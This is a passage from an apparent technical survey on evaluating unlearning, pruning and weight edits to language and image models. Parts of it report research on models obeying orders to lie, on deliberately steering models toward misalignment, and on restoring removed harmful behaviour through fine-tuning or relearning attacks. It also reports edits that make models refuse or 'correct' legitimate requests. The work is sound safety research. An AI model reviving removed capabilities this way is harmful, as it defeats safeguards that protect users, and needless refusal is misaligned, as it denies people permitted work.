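Subtracting a task vector did not change the benchmark average, but the score on shared facts fell by 36 points. The edited model also kept far more of the unwanted facts than the reference has. Jeung and colleagues made the vector by fine-tuning the model further on the removed document, and half of the texts in that document are about shared professors. The subtraction does not distinguish the facts that other documents support from those they don't.

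The score on facts found only in the other documents fell less, by 20 points. Scores on these facts depend partly on a stopping rule, because the researchers stopped each method at the first training epoch in which the score dropped below 70. No rule limited the loss of shared facts, which was the larger of the two losses in eight of the nine methods.

The benchmark average also had less room to fall than it seems. One of its six tests, BBQ, offers three options per question, and even the retrained model scored only 30% on it, no better than guessing.

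### Images next to a forgotten class

Image classifiers show the same pattern, and "close" is easier to define for them. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) removed one class from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They averaged the model's internal features over the removed class, then ranked the test images from the other nine classes by how close their features were to this average. If the removed class were cats, the nearest images would probably include dogs that look like cats.

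| Model | Accuracy on all retained test images | Accuracy on the nearest 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.8% |
| Retrained without the class | 94.7% | 81.1% |
| SalUn | 89.1% | 63.9% |
| Learn to Unlearn | 89.4% | 53.9% |
| DELETE | 94.0% | 74.4% |
| Spotter | 94.0% | 77.2% |

The original model does badly on the nearest images, presumably because it mistakes many of them for the removed class. A model without that class can't make this mistake, so it should be more accurate on them. SalUn scores 6 points higher than the original on these images, which looks like an improvement, but 17 points lower than the retrained model. DELETE matches the original over all retained images but falls about 7 points short of the retrained model near the boundary. The nearest 2% is only 180 images, so the 3-point gap between DELETE and Spotter, the paper's proposed method, could easily be chance.

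Ha and colleagues use the term "over-unlearning" for this damage, and they propose a way to measure it without any retained data. They take images of the removed class and alter them slightly, so that the original model is close to choosing another class. Then they compute

OU@ε = average of D(p̃(x), q(x))

Here x is an altered image, and ε limits how far it may differ from the real one. D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The edited model's probabilities are q, and p̃ is the original model's probabilities with the removed class dropped and the rest scaled up to sum to 1. If the original gives cat 0.6, dog 0.3 and deer 0.1, then removing cats should leave dog 0.75 and deer 0.25, so an edited model that answers "deer" has lost more than its ability to recognise cats.

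On OU@ε, the retrained model scores 0.24, worse than DELETE's 0.12, although it never learned the class and no edit damaged it. OU@ε therefore measures how closely an edit preserves the original model's tendencies. Ha and colleagues say they intend this and don't use retraining as their standard. Spotter's low score of 0.02 is unsurprising, because the method trains the model to reduce almost the same quantity. Accuracy on the nearest real images is better evidence for Spotter, since the training doesn't use them.

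### Neighbouring topics

Language models have no list of classes, so the evaluator has to decide which topics are close to the target. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) automated this for WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 questions about biological weapons that researchers often use as the target of unlearning. A language model reduced the questions to 584 topics. A search engine then found the Wikipedia articles closest to each topic by comparing numerical summaries of their text, and the language model wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article. This produced 352,961 questions at graded distances from the target.

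The researchers ask these questions before and after an edit and plot the loss at each distance:

R(x) = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after) over topics at distance x

All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B reduced accuracy most on topics near the target and less on distant ones, but the pattern varied by method. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as topics became more remote, while with gradient difference and TAR it stayed low at every distance. Earlier evaluations of the same edited models used MMLU and reported only minimal losses. Each method's pattern was nearly the same on three other base models, which suggests that it depends more on the method than on the model.

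Accuracy also fell much further on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on new questions about the same topics. So the methods had mostly suppressed correct answers to particular questions, and someone who tested only those questions would overestimate how much knowledge had been removed. The same curve can show both that a method failed to remove the target knowledge and that it damaged related knowledge.

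Testing a model on neighbouring topics doesn't determine which losses count as damage. Someone who removes knowledge of anthrax weapons may be glad to lose the neighbouring article on ricin letters as well, and Rinberg and colleagues leave that decision to the user. Their measure of distance is also imperfect, since the articles it places closest to "Agent Orange" include an album of that name and the colour orange. Damage may also spread along relations that a person wouldn't think of. *PrivUn* (2026) found that when personal information was removed, the losses spread through shared internal representations and not along explicit links such as who knew whom. An evaluator could therefore choose some neighbours by meaning and others by how similar the model's activations are.

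### Legitimate requests that resemble the target

When the target is a behaviour, its nearest neighbours are harmless requests that look like the unwanted ones. The most detailed evidence comes from a direct edit in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (October 2026). Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues wanted models to stop lying when ordered to lie. They took 25 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and prompted for a false answer and a true answer to each. Then they measured how active each input to each weight matrix was under the two orders.

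A weight's score is its absolute size multiplied by

c = v·n_F − (1 − v)·n_T

where n_F and n_T are the activity of the weight's input under the false and true orders. With the usual setting of v, c is positive only if the input is at least 2.7 times as active under the order to answer falsely. The method picks the top 4% of weights in each matrix and shrinks them, deletes them or reverses their signs. Few of these weights matter. Editing only those with positive scores, which are less than 1% of all weights, worked just as well.

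On LIARS' BENCH, which orders models to deceive the user about a fact, honest answers rose from 63.0% to 84.9% on average over five models. The edited models had passed a damage check, since the researchers allowed perplexity to rise by at most 15%. Other tests showed more:

| Model | MMLU questions it knew: change after the edit | Same questions: change after a random edit | Legitimate requests: compliance before | Compliance after |
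|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −31.9 points | −0.8 points | 96.7% | 68.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | −10.6 | −1.5 | 88.0% | 78.0% |
| Falcon3 3B | −11.1 | −5.6 | 82.7% | 70.7% |
| OLMo 2 1B | −4.9 | 0.0 | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −5.8 | −9.1 | 80.7% | 72.7% |

The legitimate requests were for a false statement in a story, in role-play or as the premise of a "what if" question, with 50 of each. Compliance fell by 8 to 29 percentage points on four models. OLMo complied slightly more often, by six requests out of 150. In role-play, Llama's compliance fell from 98% to 54%.

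The edited models rarely refused (at most 3% of the time). Instead, they corrected the false statement, for example by having the character admit that it was untrue. Counting refusals would have missed this problem, so the evaluator has to check whether the model did what the user asked.

On MMLU questions that the unedited model had answered correctly, accuracy fell by an average of 12.9 points after the edit and 3.4 after the random edit. On an ordinary sample of 2,000 MMLU questions, the edit lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, which matches the random edit's figure by coincidence. One reason for the smaller drop is that newly right answers can offset newly wrong ones in the ordinary sample, as in the item-level counts described earlier. Another is that the first, smaller test sampled a reply from the model, while the larger one only compared the probabilities of the answer letters.

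The averages depend heavily on Llama. Without Llama, the average drop is 8.1 points for the edit and about 4 for the random edit. The question sets are also small. OLMo's percentages are consistent with a set of 61 questions, which would mean its 4.9-point drop came from three answers.

### Traits far from the target

An edit can also change behaviour that has no obvious link to its purpose. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built a second edit to stop models from obeying orders to give sexist answers, and it lowered the rate of such answers from 57.9% to 24.3%. On Llama, the same edit also raised the rate of honest answers on LIARS' BENCH from 37.9% to 74.7%, although they used no prompts about lying to build it. Like the gains in science from the mathematics edits to Qwen, this suggests that the edit changed something more general than its target, in this case the model's tendency to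 obey orders that it would not otherwise act on.

An edit that usefully makes a model disobey orders to lie may also make it disobey harmless orders. The researchers asked the models to talk like a pirate, to rhyme or to write in capitals. Llama followed 95.8% of these orders before the sexism edit and 79.2% after it, and Qwen fell from 87.5% to 66.7%. Both edits had passed the same check on the validation prompts, and the losses appeared only on new prompts. The test had 24 orders, so each one changes the score by about 4 points. The honesty edit also made models worse at following instructions, lowering strict accuracy on IFEval's 541 prompts by 6.2 points on average.

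An edit can improve one kind of honesty without improving others. The honesty edit did not change how often models lied under pressure when nobody had ordered them to lie. It also failed on two of four models when a conversation already contained a false answer and the user asked again. On Falcon, honest replies in such conversations fell from 58.4% to 51.3%. Testing only with orders to lie would have made these models look much more honest.

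Parameter transfer can target such traits directly. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, fine-tune two copies of a model on small sets of opposite examples, for instance sycophantic replies (which agree with the user even when the user is wrong) and replies that don't give way. Subtracting one weight change from the other gives a direction for the behaviour, δ, which they add or subtract like any task vector:

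δ = (θ₊ − θ₀) − (θ₋ − θ₀) = θ₊ − θ₋

Ordinary task vectors can capture the topic or format of the training answers along with the trait. The method, called contrastive weight steering, addresses this weakness. Whatever both fine-tunes teach should largely cancel, leaving mostly the trait.

Fierro and Roger used the method to reduce sycophancy and, as a test, to make models misaligned, or inclined towards harmful aims. They also used it to undo side effects of fine-tuning on a task, including a rise in sycophancy and a loss of refusals, while keeping most of what the models had learned about the task. The weight edits often generalised further than activation steering to unfamiliar kinds of prompt before general capabilities declined. Strong enough edits still reduced those capabilities, so the method improves the trade-off but doesn't eliminate side effects.

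The honesty edit compares less favourably with activation steering. The edit produced more honest answers, but it lowered scores on the known MMLU questions by 12.9 points, compared with 7.5 for steering, and on IFEval by 6.2, compared with 2.0. On legitimate requests, steering reduced scores by 33 points on Llama, more than the edit did, and by 4 or less on the other models. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues applied steering to one layer and the edit to all layers, so their results don't settle whether changing weights is better than changing activations.

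An edit meant to reduce sycophancy should also be tested on prompts in which the user is right, because a model that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score on prompts in which the user is wrong. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes an activation steering experiment that included this check. Steering towards a doubting or scrutinising persona achieved 68 to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy from a purpose-built vector, and the models stayed accurate when the user was correct. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), some of the strongest steering settings degraded a Qwen model so much that a change in sycophancy could not be distinguished from general collapse.

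### What a broad battery finds, and what it gets wrong

Almost every side effect above escaped the researchers' first check, which is a good reason to test many behaviours. But each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If an edit does no harm and an evaluator runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An evaluator who wants to keep the overall risk at 5% can lower each test's false-alarm rate to 0.25%. A drop in score then has to be about 1.7 times as large to count, so the tests miss more real damage.

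The same flexibility can hide damage even when every reported result is accurate, because someone can run 20 tests and report only the six that came out well.

Naming the tests in advance helps with both problems. An evaluator can write down three or four behaviours close to the target, how each will be scored and the largest acceptable drop, then judge these tests at the usual 5% significance level or with a mild correction for multiple comparisons. The remaining tests are a search for unexpected side effects, and any that turn up need to be confirmed on new prompts.

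The honesty edit shows why researchers should settle the details of their tests in advance, as well as the list of tests. For six further tasks, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used validation data to choose the rival method for each model beforehand, so they could not have improved the results by picking weaker rivals afterwards. Of the 30 comparisons, 15 showed a clear difference, far more than the one or two expected by chance. Eight of these favoured the edit and seven favoured the rival method.

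Some of their other choices were looser. They widened the range of strengths after the first test runs, and their keyword-based scoring favoured the edit by about 30 points until they added a model as judge. On OLMo 2 7B, the edit beats a prompt that asks for honesty by 3.4 points in their main comparison but trails the same kind of prompt by 17.2 points in their study of model sizes. Different candidate settings may explain the difference, but a reader who saw only one result would think the question more settled than it is.

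### A random edit as the baseline

Any change to the weights will alter some behaviour, so a test battery also needs a random edit of the same size as a control, like the random vector in the early subtraction tests. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues deleted random weights in a 32-billion-parameter model, honest answers on LIARS' BENCH rose from 27.5% to 37.8% (95% confidence interval for the gain 5.3 to 15.3 points). Compared only with the original model, this random edit would look like a successful honesty edit. The real edit raised honest answers to 69.8%, so most of its effect depended on which weights it changed.

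The random-edit baseline also helps show whether damage comes from the choice of weights. On Llama, the random edit lowered the score on the known MMLU questions by 0.8 points and the real edit lowered it by 31.9, so the damage comes from the particular weights and a more selective edit might avoid it. On Qwen2.5 3B, the random edit lowered the score by 9.1 points and the real edit by 5.8, so there is no sign that the real edit's choice of weights caused the damage. That damage still matters to anyone who uses the model, but the remedy is probably a weaker edit rather than a different direction.

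Matching the size is difficult. The random edit changed as many weights in each layer as the real one and drew them from the same broad bands of magnitude, but the typical weight it changed was still about 2.3 times as large. This difference could explain the result on Qwen, but it makes the result on Llama more striking, because the random edit deleted larger weights there and still did almost no harm.

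A closer control is an edit made by the same procedure without the harmful ingredient. One such edit, built from two sets of truthful instructions that differed only in wording, selected 91% of the same weights as the edit built from orders to lie, at the same typical magnitude, but changed the rate of lying by 0.1 points on average.

One random edit may do more or less harm than another, so the evaluator can make 19 and rank the real edit among them. If the real edit is no more harmful than a random one, it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking worst on a given test. Treating a worst ranking as a sign of harm therefore gives a 5% false-alarm rate per test, without any assumption about how the scores vary. Running all 20 edits through the whole battery also shows on how many tests a random edit ranks worst.

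Neither precaution helps with a trait that nobody thought to test. If the researchers had not tested their sexism edit on instructions to lie, they would have missed its effect on honesty. An evaluator can reduce this risk by giving the original and edited models a large, varied sample of ordinary requests, comparing their probabilities for each next word, and reading the replies where the two differ most. This can reveal a change nobody thought to look for, but only if a request in the sample triggers it.

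## How does a targeted edit differ from pruning?

The honesty edit in the last section could delete weights, as pruning does, but the two have nearly opposite aims. People prune a model to make it use less memory or run faster while otherwise behaving as before. They make a targeted edit to change one behaviour, and they usually don't care how many weights end up at zero.

Pruning and a targeted edit can be arithmetically identical. Deleting some weights is the same as adding a vector that equals −w for each deleted weight w and zero everywhere else. Scaling that vector by 0.5 before adding it would halve those weights instead, and scaling it by 2 would reverse their signs.

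### Two pruning rules and an edit on one matrix

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. This ignores the inputs, although a small weight that reads from a very active input can matter more than a large one that reads from a quiet input. Wanda, a common pruning method for language models, therefore gives each weight the score

score = |w| × ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the overall size of the weight's input across a sample of text. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights in each row of a matrix.

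Suppose a matrix has two rows, one for each output, and takes three inputs with typical sizes of 1, 4 and 0.5. Each pruning rule removes one weight per row. On a few rare texts, the third input rises to 2 while the others are zero, and an editor wants to reverse the sign of the second output on those texts.

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Outputs on a common input (1, 4, 0.5) | Outputs on the rare input (0, 0, 2) |
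|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8, −0.3, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.9, −0.4 | −0.15, 3.70 | 1.0, −0.8 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.8, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.9, −0.4 | 1.05, 3.40 | 1.0, −0.8 |
| Wanda | 0.8, −0.3, 0 | 0.3, 0.9, 0 | −0.40, 3.90 | 0, 0 |
| Targeted edit | 0.8, −0.3, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.9, 0.4 | −0.15, 4.10 | 1.0, 0.8 |

Magnitude pruning removes a weight on the most active input, so the first output on the common input rises from −0.15 to 1.05. Wanda shifts the common outputs by at most 0.25, but it eliminates the response to the rare input. The edit achieves its intended effect by changing one weight, but it also shifts the second output on the common input by 0.40, which is more than Wanda shifted either common output by deleting two weights.

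### What counts as success

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) distinguish capability metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity, from distance metrics, which compare a compressed model's outputs with the original's. They argue that evaluating compression requires distance metrics, because a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement for the original. By that standard, any change in behaviour counts as damage, even an improvement.

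A good compression score can't show that an edit worked, because an edit has to change something and the untouched model would get a perfect score. Distance metrics are still useful if the evaluator computes them separately on the target and on everything else. The distance should be large on the target and close to zero elsewhere, but a large distance on the target doesn't show that the change was the intended one. On the rare input in the example, Wanda and the edit both change the outputs a lot, but only the edit produces the outputs the editor wanted.

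Many developers will want to both edit and compress a model, and the two steps can interfere. For image models, *PruneForget* (2026) reports that pruning and unlearning one after the other, in either order, gave worse results than a method that does both together. Evaluators should therefore test the edited model after compression, since people will use that version.

### Answers that change while accuracy holds

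Dutta and colleagues compared language models with compressed copies on seven tasks. Six ways of rounding the weights kept accuracy within 2% of the original. But with five of the six, many answers (up to 13.6%) changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which the researchers call flips. As they pruned more of Llama 2 13B's weights with Wanda, accuracy on MMLU also barely changed, but flips rose steadily.

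Gains balance losses surprisingly closely, given that on a question with four options, a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, but only one change can correct a wrong answer. The explanation is that models have lower confidence in their wrong answers, so those answers change more often. On MMLU, the average probability gap between the first and second choices of the chat version of Llama 2 70B was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Rounding the weights to four bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

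At those rates, a model with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones would change 30 of the right answers and 53 of the wrong ones. If a third of the 53 changed to the right option, the model would gain 18 right answers and lose 30. Dutta and colleagues found that the share is usually higher than a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely, and this brings the gains closer to the losses.

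Perplexity can miss changes in the same way. It depends on the average log probability of the tokens in a text, so noise that raises some log probabilities and lowers others by the same amount leaves perplexity unchanged. The differences show up in longer answers. In a test of two-turn conversations judged by GPT-4, models with many flips did noticeably worse than the original models.

A newer and much larger study confirms that flips are a general feature of compression. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, made 802 altered copies of 19 models by pruning, rounding, removing layers or adding random noise, among other methods. She counted how often the most probable next token changed when both models had read the same text. The rate closely followed a distance called total variation:

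TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

The total variation distance is calculated with a sum over all possible next tokens v, where p and q are the probabilities from the original and the altered model. The median number of flips (changed choices) per unit of total variation was 1.05, so an average distance of 0.05 means that roughly 5% of the choices change.

For a given model and set of texts, nearly all the methods, including random noise, also followed the same curve relating flips to KL divergence, another common distance. Pruning thus seems to disturb next-token choices much as random noise of the same strength would. That may be acceptable for compression, but a targeted edit's flips should be concentrated on the target. Felicio notes that two methods with equal flip rates may still differ in how much harm those flips do.

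Some flips would occur even without compression, just as some answers changed between the repeated runs described earlier. In Felicio's models, the two leading tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of positions, because 16-bit numbers are too coarse to separate them. Any tiny disturbance can flip a tie, so a flip rate near 1% may be weak evidence of an edit's effect.

Flips are also more common on some inputs than others. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues found that the images a pruned classifier stopped classifying correctly were concentrated in a small set of unusual ones. This fits the finding about narrow leads if models' top answers also tend to have narrower leads on unusual inputs. The small matrix shows another possible reason. Wanda scores weights using a sample of text, so a weight that matters only for inputs missing from the sample can get a low score and be removed. Edits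 that use a sample to decide what to protect have the same problem, so some control items should come from outside the sample.

### Deleting weights to change a behaviour

Between compression and ordinary editing are methods that delete weights in order to change what a model does. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, gave each neuron the score

score = A_forget / (A_retain + ε)

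A is the neuron's average absolute activation on the forget or retain data, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each round deleted the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores and then measured the activations again. Measuring again matters because other neurons can take over the function of deleted ones.

In a version of the language model OPT with 6.7 billion weights, reducing next-token accuracy on code by about 35% also reduced accuracy on general text by 5%. Reducing accuracy on code by about 80% lowered it on general text by 20%. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder, presumably because Python and the other languages rely on many of the same neurons.

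They also repeated the toxicity test on GPT-2 Large that Ilharco and colleagues had used for subtraction. They pruned attention neurons until perplexity had risen by 0.5, the same limit as in the earlier test, so both methods did about the same damage by that measure. Pruning reduced toxic texts from 35 in 1,000 to 3, and subtraction had reduced them from 48 to 8. The results are not fully comparable, because the unedited model's perplexity was 18.0 in one test and 16.4 in the other. The difference between 3 and 8 toxic texts could also be due to chance.

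Later work deletes far fewer weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, score individual weights by

I = w × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss on a harmful reply. Deleting a weight with score I changes L by about −I, to first order, so deleting one with a strongly negative score raises the loss and makes the reply less likely. The targeted edit deletes the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also matter for ordinary instructions.

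Deleting 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion, greatly reduced harmful replies, even when the researchers had bypassed the models' usual refusals. Deleting random weights of matching magnitude, or the next weights in the ranking, didn't reproduce the effect. Most benchmark scores stayed about the same. Instruction-following fell the most, and the edited models refused more harmless questions about financial advice. The method also failed to separate factual knowledge from other abilities, so its success with harmful replies may not extend to other targets.

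Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, deleted a similarly tiny set of weights to reduce sycophancy. The models gave in less often to users' false claims and largely kept their benchmark scores. But they also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, which is a serious fault in an assistant that looks things up. The researchers had not used such corrections to select the weights, so giving in to false claims and accepting reliable corrections probably depend on some of the same weights.

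### Task vectors with most entries removed

A method can also prune the edit instead of the model. *CATA* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this to make a CLIP model forget several image classes one after another. It fine-tunes the original model on each class, reverses the sign of the resulting task vector and keeps only its largest entries. The trimming ratio is 0.3, which appears to mean that 30% of the entries stay. For each weight, CATA then averages across the task vectors only the entries whose sign matches that of their sum, much as TIES-Merging does. This makes a later removal less likely to undo an earlier one.

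They removed five ImageNet classes in turn and compared this rule with a plain average of the vectors:

| | First class, just after its removal | First class, after all five removals | Fifth class, after all five removals | Retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64% | 64% | 90% | 59.4% |
| Plain average | 0% | 16% | 34% | 57.8% |
| CATA | 0% | 0% | 2% | 54.3% |

The model partly recovered the first class with the plain average, but the comparison doesn't hold the strength of the edit constant. A plain average presumably divides every entry by five, even where only one vector has an entry, while CATA divides by the number of vectors that agree. If so, CATA's edit is stronger at the same scaling coefficient, which would lower the scores on both forgotten and retained classes, as in the table. A plain average with a larger coefficient would have been a fairer comparison.

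In the experiment that varied how many task vector entries were kept, forgetting was incomplete when very few remained, but it soon levelled off as the share grew. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Most of the entries were therefore unnecessary for forgetting, but leaving them out did little to protect other abilities.

The first-order formula explains how this can happen. The merging method DARE drops entries at random and scales up the rest. Suppose 10,000 weights each contribute 0.001 to the shift in some output, for a total of 10. If we keep a random tenth of the entries and multiply them by ten, the expected shift is still 10, with a standard deviation of only 0.3. Unwanted shifts on other inputs are also roughly preserved if they too are the sum of many small contributions, so changing a tenth as many weights doesn't make the edit more targeted.

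### Does zeroing erase more surely than moving?

Pochinkov and Schoots expected deletion to remove a behaviour more thoroughly than methods that might only hide it, but they didn't test this because retraining large models was too expensive. Methods that adjust weights instead of deleting them can leave removed facts recoverable. When Yang and colleagues retrained edited copies of Qwen 2.5 3B on a tenth of the removed facts, accuracy on the rest rose from zero to between 5% and 53%, depending on the method.

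But deleted abilities can return too. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a small model, to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They then deleted the half of its neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. The model's F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, but retraining it for two passes through the training data brought the score back to 0.915.

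This shows that a pruned model can quickly relearn a task, but not that it had kept the old knowledge. The retraining used the whole task, and the original model had needed only three passes through the same data to learn it. Without a reference model, we can't tell how much of the recovery was ordinary learning.

Other evidence suggests that setting weights to zero does not reliably remove what a model has learned. In Orgad and colleagues' experiment, the pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, so pruning had probably disrupted the production of harmful replies but left the underlying knowledge in place. Fine-tuning on harmful examples then largely restored the deleted behaviour. In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) revived concepts that pruning had removed from image generators, raising average recognition accuracy from 8% to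 54% without any data or retraining.

The best evidence for zeroing comes from models whose training prepared them for it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only the reserved weights. On some of the other articles, they switched those weights off so that the model learned to do without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. They then trained the model on biology again and counted the steps until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained normally on everything.

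| How the model lost biology | Steps to regain it |
|---|---|
| RMU, which moves weights after ordinary training | 50 |
| Reserved weights set to zero | 350 |
| Training without biology articles | 325 |
| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science articles | 350 |

The bottom two rows provide the comparison that Lo and colleagues' experiment lacked. The zeroed model relearned about as slowly as models that had never trained on biology articles, as it should if the knowledge had been erased. An earlier version of the approach, *Gradient Routing* (2024), gave a similar result for virology in a model with 700 million weights. After brief retraining on two examples, the model's loss was still 0.182 higher on virology text than before the removal, but only 0.032 higher on general text. Both results are for small models, and neither method works on a model already trained in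 the ordinary way.

In ordinary models, the location of an edit may matter more than whether it zeroes weights or adjusts them. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) changed which sport three language models associated with certain athletes. They fine-tuned the same number of weights in different places, then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the removed information came back when they had used causal tracing to choose the weights, compared with about 20% when they had edited the feed-forward layers that look up facts about the athlete. There were at most 64 athletes and three sports, so guessing could account for part of the recovery. The lookup layers were also the better target when the researchers zeroed equal numbers of weights instead of training them.

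*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also improves resistance to relearning without deleting anything. It finds that relearning easily reverses changes to the strongest components of a model's internal activity, and it targets the weaker ones. A direct test of the original question would zero a set of weights in one copy of a model and adjust the same weights in another until both had lost the target ability equally. Both copies would then be retrained in the same way, along with a reference model that never had the ability.

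### What to hold equal

The share of weights that an edit changed doesn't measure its precision, though reports often present it that way. Orgad and colleagues found that deleting fewer than one weight in 100,000 can change how a model responds to a whole class of requests, and such a deletion can also make the model ignore good corrections. Weak random noise changes every weight but may alter few of the model's choices. In Hu and colleagues' three searches for a mathematics edit, the smallest edit gave the largest gain. The overall size of a change is slightly more informative than the number of weights changed, but it leaves out the direction.

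To compare two edits fairly, an evaluator can first match their effect on the target and then see which does less damage on the control tasks. With deletion, the evaluator can adjust the effect by deleting more or fewer weights, or by shrinking them only partway to zero. Comparing damage at equal effect is the most useful way to choose a method, because users notice the change and the damage but not the number of weights edited.

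Matching the size of the edits addresses the narrower question of whether one location is better than another. Guo and colleagues matched them by giving each location the same number of trainable weights. A stricter match would also equalise how far the weights moved, since fine-tuning can change one set much more than another.

Random deletion, matched like the random edits described earlier, tests whether the selection achieved anything. Lo and colleagues ran this control on DistilGPT2, though without matching magnitudes. Deleting the neurons they had selected for place names lowered the model's F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The selected neurons were therefore less important to the task than random ones, even though the selection method had ranked them as the most relevant. Without the random deletion, the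 small drop could have been mistaken for the result of a precise edit.
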